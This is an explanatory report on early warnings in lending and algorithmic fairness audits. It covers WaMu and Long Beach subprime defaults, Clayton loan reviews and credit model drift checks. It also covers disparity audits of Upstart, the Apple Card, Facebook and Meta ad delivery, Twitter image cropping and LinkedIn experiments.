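The Senate report uses the term "early payment default" for a missed payment within three months of the lender selling the loan to investors. People usually lose jobs or fall ill later than that, so such a quick default typically points to a fault in underwriting, the checks a lender makes before approving a loan. A lender that counts early defaults each month can learn within a few months, instead of a year or two, that its standards have slipped.

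### Six vintages, each worse than the last

Subprime lending grew much as in the example. Demyanyk and Van Hemert (2011) analyzed individual loan records in *Understanding the Subprime Mortgage Crisis*. Their earlier account for general readers describes a database that covered about half the subprime market. The number of new loans per year more than quadrupled after 2001, and the average loan almost doubled in size.

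After each loan's performance was adjusted for differences in borrowers, loan terms and economic conditions, including house prices, loan quality had declined for six consecutive years before the crisis. Rapidly rising house prices between 2003 and 2005 hid much of this decline in the raw default figures, because borrowers who couldn't keep up with their mortgages could sell the house at a profit or borrow more against it instead of defaulting.

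To see what the adjustment does in a simplified case, suppose that 8% of one year's loans go bad while house prices rise by 5%, and that 8% of a later year's loans go bad while prices rise by 12%. If each extra percentage point of price growth normally prevents 0.5 percentage points of defaults, only 4.5% of the later loans would have gone bad had they been as good as the earlier ones. The later loans were much worse, but the unadjusted default rates are equal because prices rose faster.

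A lender could have done most of this at the time. It had data on its own vintages, and it could have estimated the effect of house prices by comparing cities where they were soaring with cities where they were nearly flat, without waiting for prices to fall nationally. Demyanyk and Van Hemert conclude that the problems could have been detected long before the crisis. They also find that securitizers, the firms that bundle loans and sell shares in the bundles to investors, were partly aware of the decline. But Demyanyk and Van Hemert did their calculation after the crash, when everyone knew which adjustment mattered.

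Other economists put more of the blame on the fall in house prices, the size of which nobody could have predicted from loan records. Gerardi (2008) found that the average loan from 2006 defaulted more often than the riskiest category of loans from 2004. The mix of loans had changed too little to explain this. House price growth had begun to collapse in the spring of 2006, and Gerardi reasons that anyone who invested heavily in subprime loans in 2005 and 2006 must have expected prices to hold up or thought that a fall would barely raise defaults. Later research reported in Inside Mortgage Finance's *Subprime Defaults Largely Tied to Home Prices* (2015) also attributes most of the difference in defaults between the 2003 loans and those of 2006 and 2007 to house prices.

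The two explanations are compatible, since a weak borrower with no equity in the house is the first to default when the house's price drops. Adjusted vintages would have shown a lender that it increasingly depended on rising prices, but not when the rise would end. A lender that acted on that in 2004 would have lost business to rivals for two years before it was proved right. WaMu's chief risk officer, Jim Vanasek, later testified that he made this case to the chief executive, Kerry Killinger, in 2004. He wanted the bank to take out a full-page newspaper advertisement disavowing practices such as subprime loans for the full price of a house. He admitted that the bank would lose market share by doing so, and he got no response.

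Credit officers had also warned WaMu's board, when it discussed a plan to make more high-risk loans, that losses would probably lag by several years. The directors therefore knew that low losses in the first years would be little evidence that the loans were sound.

### When lenders collected only what the model scored

A loan officer who meets a borrower can learn things that a credit score leaves out, such as whether the borrower's employer is about to close. Economists call this soft information. A lender that keeps the loan has a reason to collect it, but a lender that sells the loan earns nothing by doing so, because investors set the price from the reported numbers, mainly the credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value.

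Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical reported numbers and 100 of them would default if given a loan. A careful loan officer identifies and rejects 60 of those 100, so the lender makes 940 loans, of which 40 default. A model fitted to those loans predicts a 4.3% default rate for such borrowers. Later the lender starts selling its loans and stops screening applicants beyond their reported numbers. All 1,000 applicants now get loans and 10% default, but the model still predicts 4.3% because none of its inputs has changed.

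Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, first looked for this in the interest rates on securitized subprime mortgages issued from 1997 to 2006. A lender that uses soft information will charge different rates to two borrowers who look the same on paper. As lenders sold more of their loans, rates came to depend only on the variables that investors could see, and a loan's rate became a worse predictor of whether it would default.

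They then fitted a default model to loans from the early years, when lenders sold fewer of them, and applied it to later loans. The model predicted too few defaults, and its errors were concentrated among borrowers for whom soft information is most valuable, such as those who had supplied little documentation. Random error would not produce this pattern, but falling house prices might explain part of it, because they also hurt the weakest borrowers most.

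Another group of economists, An and colleagues, measured the size of such an error in 2012. They fitted a model to fixed-rate subprime loans from 2003 and used it to forecast defaults among loans from 2006. The model predicted roughly 40% too few defaults, or about 12 for every 20 that occurred.

False information has a similar effect to missing information, because a model treats an invented salary like a real one. In *Liar's Loan*, Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil examined loans from one large national mortgage bank between 2004 and 2008. Loans that came through brokers were delinquent more often than the bank's own, and the recorded characteristics of borrowers and loans explained over three quarters of that gap. They did not explain the delinquency gap between loans with full documentation and loans with little. Borrowers' false incomes may account for about half of that second gap.

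Mortgage default models also failed when private securitization hardly existed, so selling loans can't be the only reason that credit models fail. The interest-rate test is still useful for early warning because it doesn't require waiting for defaults. Each quarter, a bank can check how much of the variation in its interest rates the reported variables explain. If that share keeps rising, loan officers have probably stopped using anything else. The score was accurate while lenders used it alongside other checks and became less accurate when it replaced them, as Goodhart's law would predict.

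The official US inquiry into the crisis concluded that people had ignored warnings and had too often let models replace judgement. It refused to blame "computer models gone haywire". A court filing by the National Credit Union Administration (2015) reproduces its conclusions.

### Early payment defaults at Long Beach

WaMu bought the subprime lender Long Beach in 1999. All of Long Beach's loans came through outside brokers, and it paid the staff who worked with those brokers according to loan volume. In early 2003, a review found critical errors in 109 of 271 loans (40%), and WaMu's lawyers stopped Long Beach from securitizing loans until it improved. Long Beach resumed securitizing loans in 2004.

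Long Beach then relaxed its standards and began selling loans under a new kind of contract. If the borrower missed the first payment after the sale, Long Beach had to buy the loan back at face value plus any premium the investor had paid. WaMu's general auditor later wrote that this clause had "brought to the surface" the effect of the looser standards.

WaMu reviewed 213 loans whose borrowers had missed their first payment in March, April or May 2005. Its early findings, ready by November, were that almost all of the defaults had been preventable or detectable and that existing controls had failed in 60% of cases. The borrower's signature varied on 14% of the loans, and 5% had correction fluid on the documents. The reviewers did not check a matching group of loans whose borrowers were paying, so these percentages don't show how many good loans had similar problems in their files.

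Long Beach had to buy back loans worth nearly $837 million, at a net loss of about $107 million. At the end of 2005 WaMu fired Long Beach's senior managers and put the company under David Schneider, president of WaMu's home loans division. In January 2006 it also stopped selling loans with the automatic buyback clause, which reduced the cost of early defaults to WaMu but did not improve the loans.

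Repurchases rose again in 2006, to more than 5,200 loans worth $875 million, nearly half of them because of early defaults. In April, WaMu's president, Steve Rotella, told Killinger that delinquencies at Long Beach were up 140% and that the 2005 vintage was doing much worse than earlier ones. "It is ugly," he wrote. A review in January 2007 found that every vintage since 2002 had performed worse than the one before.

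WaMu's federal regulator had also looked at vintages, but someone at the agency wrote in an internal e-mail that Long Beach's 2003 and 2004 loans appeared to be about average for the industry. Loans were getting worse across the industry, so a lender's loans could stay average while getting worse every year.

Subprime delinquencies surged after house prices stopped climbing in late 2006, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The housing and mortgage markets collapsed in mid-2007, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General (2010). Long Beach's early defaults appeared about a year and a half before the surge and more than two years before the collapse. The case counts as caught and acted on because WaMu replaced the managers and, by Rotella's account, cut Long Beach's volume every quarter from the start of 2006. But the response was weak. WaMu and Long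 Beach securitized $29 billion of subprime loans in 2006, more than in any other year, and in early 2007 a new review again traced over 70% of first-payment defaults to operational failures such as missed fraud flags. WaMu closed its subprime business in September 2007, after investors had stopped buying.

Early payment defaults also give no warning about loans that become expensive later. WaMu approved many borrowers based on whether they could afford a low starting rate that would rise after a few years. Such a borrower pays on time at first and looks like a success. Schneider admitted in November 2007 that the bank had expected these loans to last about two years and "never really anticipated the rate adjustments". Federal regulators had told banks in October 2006 to check whether applicants could afford the full rate. An analyst at WaMu calculated that doing so for all loans would reduce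 volume by 33%. This was a warning that a third of the bank's lending depended on a test that ignored the later payments, but the chief risk officer at the time wrote that it was an argument for waiting until the bank had to comply.

### A fraud review that managers did not act on

WaMu's two best-documented fraud warnings came from its loan offices in Downey and Montebello, in low-income areas of Los Angeles. The loan officer heading each office had repeatedly won awards for loan volume. In 2005, after three years of confirmed fraud at the two offices, a WaMu team that investigated risky loans examined every loan the offices had produced over a two-month period.

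The team ran all 751 loans through fraud-detection software. It then selected 180 for detailed review, made up of every loan the software had flagged and a tenth of the rest. By November it had finished reviewing 129, and 42% of those contained suspicious activity or fraud. In one file, the team confirmed that the borrower's identity, income and savings were all false.

The 42% figure can't be applied to all of the offices' loans, because most of the files the team read had looked suspicious from the start. If the 180 loans included every flagged loan and a tenth of the others, the software must have flagged about 117 and the team must have added about 63. The roughly 54 bad files are 7% of all 751 loans. The true rate of fraud could not be lower than that and was probably higher, since the unread files probably contained more.

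Two higher fraud rates, 58% for one loan officer and 83% for the other, became better known. They come from an August 2005 e-mail to Vanasek, which described them as shares of the cases that colleagues had already referred to the investigators. *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (Levin, 2010) repeated them at a hearing on bank regulators. The figures show that the referrals were usually right, but they are weak evidence of how common fraud was in the offices as a whole.

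The payment records are harder to dismiss because they covered the loan officers' ordinary business. The delinquency rate on the Montebello officer's loans was nearly four times the rate for WaMu's retail loans overall (289% worse), and the rate on the Downey officer's loans was more than two and a half times the overall rate. With these figures and the fraud review, WaMu had evidence of both a bad outcome and its likely cause in time to prevent two more years of lending.

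On November 18, 2005, the chief credit officer for home loans presented the findings to Schneider and the head of sales. She reported that people were "taking this very seriously" and had asked for more data, which the team prepared over the weekend. The records end there. WaMu disciplined nobody, and the two loan officers kept lending and won trips to Hawaii for their sales. Apart from holding some training sessions, WaMu did little of what the team had recommended. Vanasek retired the next month, and no one told his successor about the findings.

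In June 2007 AIG, which insured some of the mortgages, contacted WaMu about false documents in loans from Montebello. When WaMu didn't respond, AIG went to the state insurance regulator. WaMu investigated again and found signs of fraud or misrepresentation in 62% of a sample of Montebello's loans from September and October 2007. Its investigators discovered that colleagues had reported the same thing in 2005. Schneider told them that he remembered little about the earlier findings and thought somebody had resolved the matter. The offices closed in April 2008 as part of a general reduction in the business.

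The written report reached senior managers about a year before delinquencies surged, and they made no changes at the offices, so the case belongs under "seen and overruled". No document records a decision to tolerate fraud. Managers asked for more information, then moved on to other matters. The head of sales, who was at the meeting, ran a business that rewarded volume. Vanasek blamed the pay system and said loan staff constantly threatened to leave for a rival if WaMu rejected applications they submitted.

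According to Vanasek, fraud extended beyond those two offices. The mortgage insurer Radian reviewed 133 randomly selected loans that WaMu had made in 2006 and 2007 and rated the bank "unacceptable". One loan of $484,500 went to a sign designer who claimed to earn $34,000 a month. An automated check valued the house at $321,000.

Most of the losses from such loans fell on others. Vanasek agreed at the Senate hearing that WaMu was not particularly worried about Long Beach's loans because it sold them and passed on the risk. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that WaMu sometimes securitized loans it had identified as likely to become delinquent. In those cases the bank's forecasts worked well, and it used them to choose which loans to sell.

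### What Clayton's reviewers found, and what buyers accepted

Investment banks that bought mortgages to securitize them could pay an independent firm to check the loans. Clayton Holdings was the largest of these firms. Keith Johnson, its president from 2006, also knew the lending side. He told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) that he had run the mortgage lender Long Beach for about nine months in 2005.

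*Testimony of Vicki Beal* (Beal, 2010) explains how the reviews worked. The client chose a sample, generally 10 to 20% of the loans it was considering buying. Clayton's reviewers compared each file with the seller's lending rules, the client's limits and the law. They gave the top grade to loans that met the rules and the middle grade to loans that broke a rule but had other strengths, and failed the rest. The seller could then supply missing papers, and the client could waive a failure and buy the loan anyway. Clayton sent its client a daily summary.

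Clayton reviewed about 911,000 loans and failed 255,802 of them (28%), according to Credit Slips' *They Really Did Know the Loans Were Bad…* (2010). HuffPost reports that the figures cover January 2006 to June 2007. Clients waived more than 100,000 of the failures (39%), so about 11% of all the loans reviewed were accepted despite failing. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *All In*, a chapter of its 2011 report, treats these reviews as part of a wider breakdown in disclosure to investors.

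The loans that nobody reviewed matter more than the waivers. Suppose a bank wants to buy 10,000 loans and has Clayton check 1,000 of them, chosen at random. Clayton fails 280, of which the bank waives 109 and rejects 171. The bank buys the other 9,000 without review, and if they resemble the sample, 2,520 of them would have failed. The bank ends up with 9,829 loans, of which 2,629 are below standard, so the review has only lowered the substandard share from 28% to 26.7%. A seller could also put rejected loans into another pool and hope they would miss the next sample, a practice Johnson described as "three strikes".

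Johnson told the commission that as many as 28% of the loans Clayton's clients passed on to investors may have failed to meet basic standards. HuffPost reports that Clayton wrote to the commission two weeks later to say his statement was inaccurate. The example suggests that his figure could have been nearly right, but only if the samples were random. Some clients sampled the loans that worried them most, and Clayton generally didn't know which kind of sample it had.

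A failing grade was also a rough measure of risk. Beal said that a failing grade did not mean a loan was likely to go bad, and that a top grade did not mean it was likely to perform. A loan could break the rules because the borrower had a score of 640 instead of the required 650, or because the borrower's stated income made no sense for the job. Risky loans could also pass, because reviewers did not check whether documents were authentic and a seller's rules could be lax. Measuring how well the grades predicted default would require tracking passed, failed and waived loans separately as they aged.

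A 28% failure rate in a sample should have prompted a bank to look further, even if the grading was rough. Some buyers asked for a larger sample, but buyers also used the results to negotiate a lower price, which didn't protect the investors who later bought the securities. Beal knew of no case in which investors or rating agencies received Clayton's reports, and as far as Clayton knew, the sale documents didn't mention its work.

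The first of these reviews came roughly a year before delinquencies surged. The waived loans count as "seen and overruled" because someone at the bank had to approve each waiver, though Beal's testimony doesn't show how senior those people were. The sample made it obvious that the unreviewed loans probably had similar problems, but the banks mostly went ahead, either without making that inference or despite making it.

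### Checking whether a model still fits

Lenders routinely monitor their credit models for drift, a change that makes a model fitted to old data unreliable for new applicants. A common check, the population stability index (PSI), compares how applicants are spread across score bands now with how they were spread when the lender built the model:

PSI = sum over bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

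Suppose the low, middle and high score bands used to contain 25%, 50% and 25% of applicants, and now contain 35%, 45% and 20%. The bands contribute 0.034, 0.005 and 0.011 to the population stability index (PSI), for a total of 0.05. A common rule of thumb treats a PSI below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a major change. But if applicants in the three bands default at rates of 12%, 6% and 2%, the shift raises the expected default rate from 6.5% to 7.3%, which may be enough to wipe out a lender's profit.

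The thresholds also ignore sample size. When nothing has changed, chance alone produces an average PSI of about

(number of bands − 1) × (1 ÷ old sample size + 1 ÷ new sample size)

With ten bands and 100 applicants in each sample, the value expected from chance alone is 0.18, so a small lender would get frequent false alarms. With 100,000 applicants in each sample, it is 0.0002, so a large lender that waits for 0.1 will ignore changes far too big to be due to chance.

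In the subprime boom, the index would have had a more basic weakness, because it measures the mix of borrowers, and Gerardi found that the mix had changed too little to explain the defaults. Borrowers with the same reported numbers had become riskier. If every score band keeps its share of applicants while its default rate doubles, the PSI is zero.

To detect that, a lender has to compare predictions with results for each score band in each vintage, measuring every vintage at the same age. Suppose the model expects 2% of borrowers in a band to be 60 days late after six months, and 2.6% are. In a vintage of 1,000 loans, that is 26 late borrowers instead of 20, which could easily be luck. In a vintage of 10,000, it is 260 instead of 200, which is very unlikely to be luck. This comparison takes six months, while the PSI requires no wait, but it would pick up false incomes and lost soft information.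 It would still need an adjustment for house prices, since a boom helps borrowers keep up with their payments.

A lender also sees repayment results only for the applicants it approves. If it responds to a warning by rejecting everyone who scores below 620, it won't learn whether they would have repaid. To find out, it can approve a small random share of them and accept the extra losses, much as a platform accepts some cost to maintain a holdout group.

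Longer loans leave a lender more time to act on such checks. A car loan usually runs for several years, so a lender that notices early missed payments can change its standards before most of the losses arrive. A typical pay-later plan splits a purchase into four payments over six weeks, and the lender knows the final result for a whole vintage within about two months. It can then correct a bad model quickly if it hasn't expanded too fast in the meantime. But its records will still look healthy if customers keep up their instalments by borrowing elsewhere or falling behind on the rent.

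## Audits that compare groups in lending, ad delivery and image cropping

A lender can track repayment for every loan vintage and still miss that its model has started rejecting more applicants from one group, because rejected applicants leave no repayment record. Someone has to break down the decisions by race, sex or age to notice the change, much as Instagram broke down its survey answers by age.

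Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan, 8,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B. The old model approves 36% of group A and 34% of group B. A new model approves 40% and 30%. Total approvals rise from 3,560 to 3,800, so a team that watches only the total will call the new model a success, even though it approves 80 fewer people in group B.

### The adverse impact ratio

The adverse impact ratio is one group's approval rate divided by that of the most favoured group. In the example it falls from 0.94 (34 ÷ 36) to 0.75 (30 ÷ 40). A ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination, according to a rule of thumb developed by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. A lender can calculate the ratio long before any lawsuit, on the day it makes its decisions.

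The ratio is a crude measure because it doesn't reflect the size of the gap in percentage points. If a lender approves 80% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is 0.89, which passes. Approval rates of 5% and 10% give a ratio of 0.5, which fails, although the gap is only half as wide. The ratio can also mislead when samples are small. With 100 applicants in each group, a difference between approval rates of 30% and 40% could easily be due to chance, but with 1,000 in each group, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

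Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* that a low ratio may also simply reflect differences in creditworthiness. US law allows for this in cases of "disparate impact", meaning harm to a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The ratio helps answer only the first question a court asks, which is whether the model puts the group at a disadvantage. The court then asks whether the model serves a legitimate business need, and finally whether another model would serve that need with less disadvantage.

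### The search for a less discriminatory model

Two variables may contain nearly the same information about default while only one is closely linked with race. If the lender drops that one, its predictions get slightly worse, but it approves more people from the disadvantaged group.

Modern credit models have too many variables for anyone to find such cases by hand. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) describes an automated search. Software retrains the model with many combinations of its existing variables and different settings, and records each version's prediction error and adverse impact ratios. The people running the search then discard any version that predicts meaningfully worse or creates a substantial gap for another group.

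It is hard to decide how much accuracy a lender should give up. Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, and the company it was monitoring never agreed on how much.

### Upstart and its monitor

Upstart runs an online lending platform whose model uses, among other inputs, where applicants went to college. In February 2020 a campaign group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, reported that applicants from historically Black colleges and Hispanic-serving institutions paid more for loans than otherwise similar people. Upstart disputed this. The group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund wrote to the company in July, and in December the three agreed to let Relman Colfax test the model and publish the results.

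By then Upstart had stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores. It grouped them by graduates' average income instead, and adjusted for the colleges it classed as minority-serving to put them on a par with the rest.

The final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), found no evidence that any single variable stood in for race, national origin or sex. But the model approved Black applicants at less than 90% of the rate for white applicants. The monitor used 90% as its threshold instead of the usual 80%. The gap appeared in data from early 2021 and again a year later. The exact ratios are confidential.

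The monitor found differences in interest rates that disadvantaged Black, Hispanic and female applicants, but they were too small to pass its threshold. Protect Borrowers' *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024), which announced the report, was a little too generous in saying that the monitor found no pricing disparities.

The search turned up two alternatives worth comparing with the original model.

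| Change from the original | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of the banks and investors who fund the loans | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Model 4 would have brought every group's ratio up to at least 0.9, but the monitor thought it was too inaccurate to recommend. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, which narrowed the gap and predicted defaults as well as the original model did. Upstart's measure of error also covers early repayment, so Model 2's higher error apparently came from there. The profit figures assume that the original model was right about every borrower, which Relman Colfax knew was untrue.

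Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor asked it to apply the same method to later versions. The company adopted nearly everything except the rule on accuracy. The monitor had estimated how much the original model's average error would vary by luck from one set of borrowers to another. The answer was about 10 points, and it proposed to accept any alternative within that range. Upstart wanted to compare the two models on the same borrowers. Invented figures for five test groups show why this matters:

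| Prediction error | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 120 | 110 | 130 | 90 | 110 |
| Alternative | 104 | 125 | 114 | 135 | 95 | 114.6 |

The original model's average is uncertain by about 7 points, so under the monitor's rule an alternative that is 4.6 points worse is acceptable. But the alternative did worse in all five groups, so Upstart would conclude that it really is less accurate.

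Upstart is right on that narrow point. The monitor, Relman Colfax, replies that a real loss can still be too small to matter, and it had some evidence. In one experiment, an alternative model was 8.9 points worse on borrowers from the same years as the training data, but only 0.4 points worse on borrowers from the following quarter. Relman Colfax treats this result with caution because the experiment used a simplified model and later data had influenced the choice of variables.

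The monitor's rule also has a weakness, because the range depends on how much testing the lender does. With 15 test groups instead of five, the 10 points shrink to about 5, even though a given loss of accuracy costs the lender the same. Some lenders avoid this by using a fixed limit, such as a 5% drop in performance.

The monitor, Relman Colfax, has a stronger argument about the consequences of Upstart's position. A company tunes its existing model to do well on its chosen measure, so alternative models usually score worse on it. A company that accepts no loss on that measure will therefore rarely adopt an alternative, and Relman Colfax warns that the whole search for one could become "window-dressing".

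Upstart acted on the complaint about test scores within months, after outsiders raised it. The approval gap fits "seen and overruled" better, though imperfectly. Upstart now searches for alternatives before each update and says its newer technique can reduce disparities. But it plans to use that technique on approval gaps only when the ratio falls below 0.8, and the monitor did not check the results. National Mortgage News quotes the company as calling the gap "an industry-wide challenge". That claim has some support, since the monitor says credit models often show a gap of this size for at least one group. A ratio below 0.9 is therefore a common warning sign and a poor guide to which lenders are behaving worst.

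### A test based on profit

Comparing default rates can give a misleading answer about whether a lender favours one group. Suppose a lender accepts everyone whose risk of default is below 10%. If the accepted members of one group have an average risk of 4% and those of another have 7%, their default rates will differ even though both groups faced the same rule.

Coots and colleagues compared profits instead. A lender that prices risk correctly charges riskier borrowers more, so it should earn about the same return on every group. A group that yields unusually high returns is probably paying too much. The researchers obtained data on 79,251 three-year loans that a large, unnamed US online platform made in 2019, including all the variables in the platform's model.

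Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3 to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. The pricing appears to have favoured Black borrowers and men and overcharged women. The lender didn't intend this, because it was aiming for higher returns from Black borrowers and men than from most other groups. The cause seems to be a model that underestimates risk for Black borrowers and overestimates it for women.

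The platform had to estimate race from surnames and addresses, and sex from first names. It also withheld its risk scores, so the researchers built a similar model to look for the errors. They could study profits only on loans that people received, so the result doesn't show whether the platform wrongly rejected Black applicants. A lender could reject too many people from a group and still undercharge those it accepts.

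Including race and sex in the model would correct the prices, but US law forbids it. The profit test also needs repayment histories, so on a three-year loan it can take years to show how much women are overpaying. The adverse impact ratio can be calculated immediately but is harder to interpret.

### The Apple Card, a false alarm

On November 7, 2019, a tech entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his Apple Card had a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple replied that much the same had happened to him and his wife. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, raised both women's limits within days.

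The New York State Department of Financial Services then examined the bank's decisions on nearly 400,000 applicants in the state, from the card's launch that August until the first complaints. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The bank could also explain its decision on every person who had complained to the department. Spouses who shared their money often had different credit records, for example because only one was named on the mortgage.

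The tweets were a false alarm about unlawful sex discrimination, but they were justified as complaints about service. Goldman Sachs staff couldn't explain the bank's decisions to customers, who had to wait six months before they could appeal against a credit limit. The bank dropped the waiting period after the tweets.

The finding is narrow because the department used regression, which compares men and women while holding other facts about them constant. As Coots and colleagues explain, if a model ignores sex and an auditor controls for everything the model uses, the auditor will find no effect of sex, however large the overall gap between men and women. Suppose more husbands than wives have a mortgage in their own name, and the bank gives higher limits to people with a mortgage. Women will get lower limits on average, and the regression will attribute the difference to mortgages.

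Relman Colfax avoided this in its first test of Upstart by comparing raw approval rates. The New York report doesn't give approval rates for men and women, so outsiders can't calculate the Apple Card's adverse impact ratio. Regardless of its findings on the card, the department wrote that unequal access to credit remains a "systemic problem".

### How identical Facebook ads reached different people

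A lender knows which applicants it has turned down. But when an ad system rates a job advertisement as more "relevant" to men, the women who never see it don't know they missed it, and the advertiser may not know either.

Facebook holds an auction each time it has space for an ad. The winner depends on the advertiser's bid, how likely the user is to respond and how interesting the system expects the user to find the ad. This can turn a small difference in predicted clicks into a large difference in who sees the ad. In a simplified example, an advertiser bids $1 per click for a job ad, and the system predicts that 1.6% of men and 1.4% of women will click. The ad is then worth 1.6 cents per view for men and 1.4 cents for women. If a rival ad is worth 1.5 cents for everyone, the job ad wins every auction for men and loses every auction for women.

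For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues spent over $8,500 on Facebook ads to test the live delivery system from outside. They ran sets of ads at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, and changed only the content. The ads in each set therefore faced the same competition, so any difference in who saw them had to come from how Facebook's system treated the content.

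In the most extreme case, ads for jobs in the lumber industry reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. Job ads for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% women, and job ads for taxi drivers reached one that was 75% Black. The audiences for housing ads ranged from 51% Black to over 72% Black.

Facebook doesn't report users' race, so the researchers uploaded lists of North Carolina voters, with white voters from some areas and Black voters from others, and inferred race from the location of each view. They repeated the housing ad test with the areas swapped, in case people in one region preferred a certain type of home. They didn't do this for the job ads, so regional tastes might explain part of the racial gap there. The figures on sex don't have this problem because Facebook reported them directly.

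The skew was present from the start of each run, before many people could have responded, so users' clicks weren't the main cause. When the researchers swapped the pictures on a bodybuilding ad and a cosmetics ad after six and a half hours, the audiences reversed within an hour. They also made pictures almost completely transparent, so that people saw a white square while the image data stayed in the file. Ads with invisible "masculine" pictures still reached more men than ads with invisible "feminine" ones. Software was evidently classifying the pictures and predicting who would be interested.

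The advertiser's budget had a separate effect on who saw an ad. With the same ad and targeting, a very low daily budget reached an audience that was over 55% male, while a high budget reached one that was under 45% male. Ali and colleagues suspect that women cost more to reach, so an advertiser with little money loses more of the auctions for them. A small employer could therefore reach mostly men just because its budget was low.

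### The settlement and the variance reduction system

The US housing department had already taken legal action against Facebook when these results appeared. The company replied that the department had "no evidence" that its delivery system discriminated. The experiments provided some evidence, but changing the system took another three years. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta in what it called its first case on algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act, and the two settled within a week.

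According to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid $115,054, the highest penalty the law then allowed. It also stopped offering housing advertisers a tool called Special Ad Audience. The more important term required Meta to build a system it named the Variance Reduction System. The Justice Department explained in January 2023 that the system is meant to make the people who see a housing ad more similar as a group to the people the advertiser made eligible to see it.

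Variance here is the difference between those two audiences. If 50% of the eligible users are women but only 43% of the views go to women, the variance for sex is 7%. The settlement set targets for the share of ads that must stay within 10% and within 5%. Meta met all of them between May and August 2024, according to Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), by the firm that Meta proposed as reviewer and the government accepted. For ads with at least 300 views, the results were:

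| Measure | Maximum variance | Required share of ads | Achieved share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex | 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

About one housing ad in six therefore still missed the 10% mark on race. Guidehouse recalculated these shares from totals that Meta supplied and got the same results. This confirms the arithmetic but is not an independent measurement.

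*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) offers better evidence from outside the company. In its experiments with real ads, Meta's system did reduce variance, but it also raised the advertiser's cost for each person reached, so the same budget showed the ad to fewer people. The researchers built an alternative that reached more people in every group at a lower cost, which suggests that this side effect was avoidable.

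They also criticise the settlement's targets for counting views instead of people, since 1,000 views by women could mean 1,000 women or 200 women who each saw the ad five times. Meta can also meet the targets by taking opportunities away. If 6,000 men and 4,000 women would have seen an ad for a flat, Meta could balance the audience by showing it to 2,000 fewer men, without reaching any more women. A measure adopted to protect people from one kind of optimization can become a target that a company meets without helping them.

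Meta volunteered to use the system for job and credit ads too, but it covers only ads that advertisers themselves label as housing, employment or credit (Ebadolahi, 2025, *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*). Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor gives June 27, 2026 as the end of the court's oversight. The case counts as caught and acted on, though late. The change came from the Justice Department's lawsuit, which was filed 38 months after the first published measurements.

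### Twitter's image cropping

Twitter used to crop tall pictures in its feed using a model trained to predict where people look first. The model scored each point in a picture, and Twitter cropped around the highest-scoring point. In September 2020, users posted long images with a white face at one end and a Black face at the other, and found that the preview often showed the white face.

Twitter replied that it had tested the model before launch and found no racial or gender bias, but that it should have published the analysis. The following month it said it would rely less on automatic cropping. Its researchers then ran a larger test, pairing pictures of people from different groups and counting how often the model kept each group in the crop. In May 2021 they reported an 8% difference from equal treatment in favour of women over men, and a 4% difference in favour of white people over Black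 people. The difference in favour of white people was 7% among women and 2% among men.

These gaps are much smaller than the users' most striking examples had suggested, which isn't surprising, because people share the examples that shock them. But the users had noticed a real problem that Twitter's earlier test had missed. As in the ad auction, a slightly higher score was enough to win the whole preview. By the time Twitter published the figures, it had begun showing most pictures on phones uncropped, because it had concluded that people should decide how to crop a picture.

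This is the clearest case in the section of a company noticing a warning sign and acting on it. Twitter made the change about eight months after the first complaints. The decision was also easy, because Twitter lost little by withdrawing the model, whereas Upstart's partners stood to lose profit and Meta's advertisers had to pay more.

### LinkedIn's inequality checks

All these audits took place after launch. LinkedIn's researchers proposed in 2020 to look for unequal effects inside ordinary A/B tests, using an index of inequality that economists apply to incomes. One version of it is

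inequality = 1 − (average of √x)² ÷ average of x

where x is what each person gets, such as the number of replies from employers. Suppose everyone gets four replies. The average is 4 and the index is 0. After a change, half the users get nine and the other half get one. The average rises to 5, so the test looks like a success, but the index rises to 0.2.

The researchers applied the method to thousands of LinkedIn experiments and published examples of changes that widened or narrowed such gaps. A company can use the method without knowing anyone's race or sex, but for that reason it can't show which groups are losing. If a change shifted replies from women to men who had equally few, the index might hardly move.

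### Who raised the alarm first

In every case here that led a company to change something, outsiders raised the problem first. Campaigners questioned Upstart's use of college data, researchers bought Facebook ads to test how they were delivered, and users tested Twitter's cropping. The official audits came later and mostly established how large the problem was. Upstart's approval gap is a partial exception. The campaigners had complained about colleges and prices, and the monitor, which would not have existed without them, discovered the gap in approvals.

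The Apple Card case shows that an outside complaint is a reason to measure how a system treats different groups, but a poor substitute for measuring it. Two couples' experiences started a national argument about sexist algorithms, but only the bank's records on hundreds of thousands of people could test the accusation.

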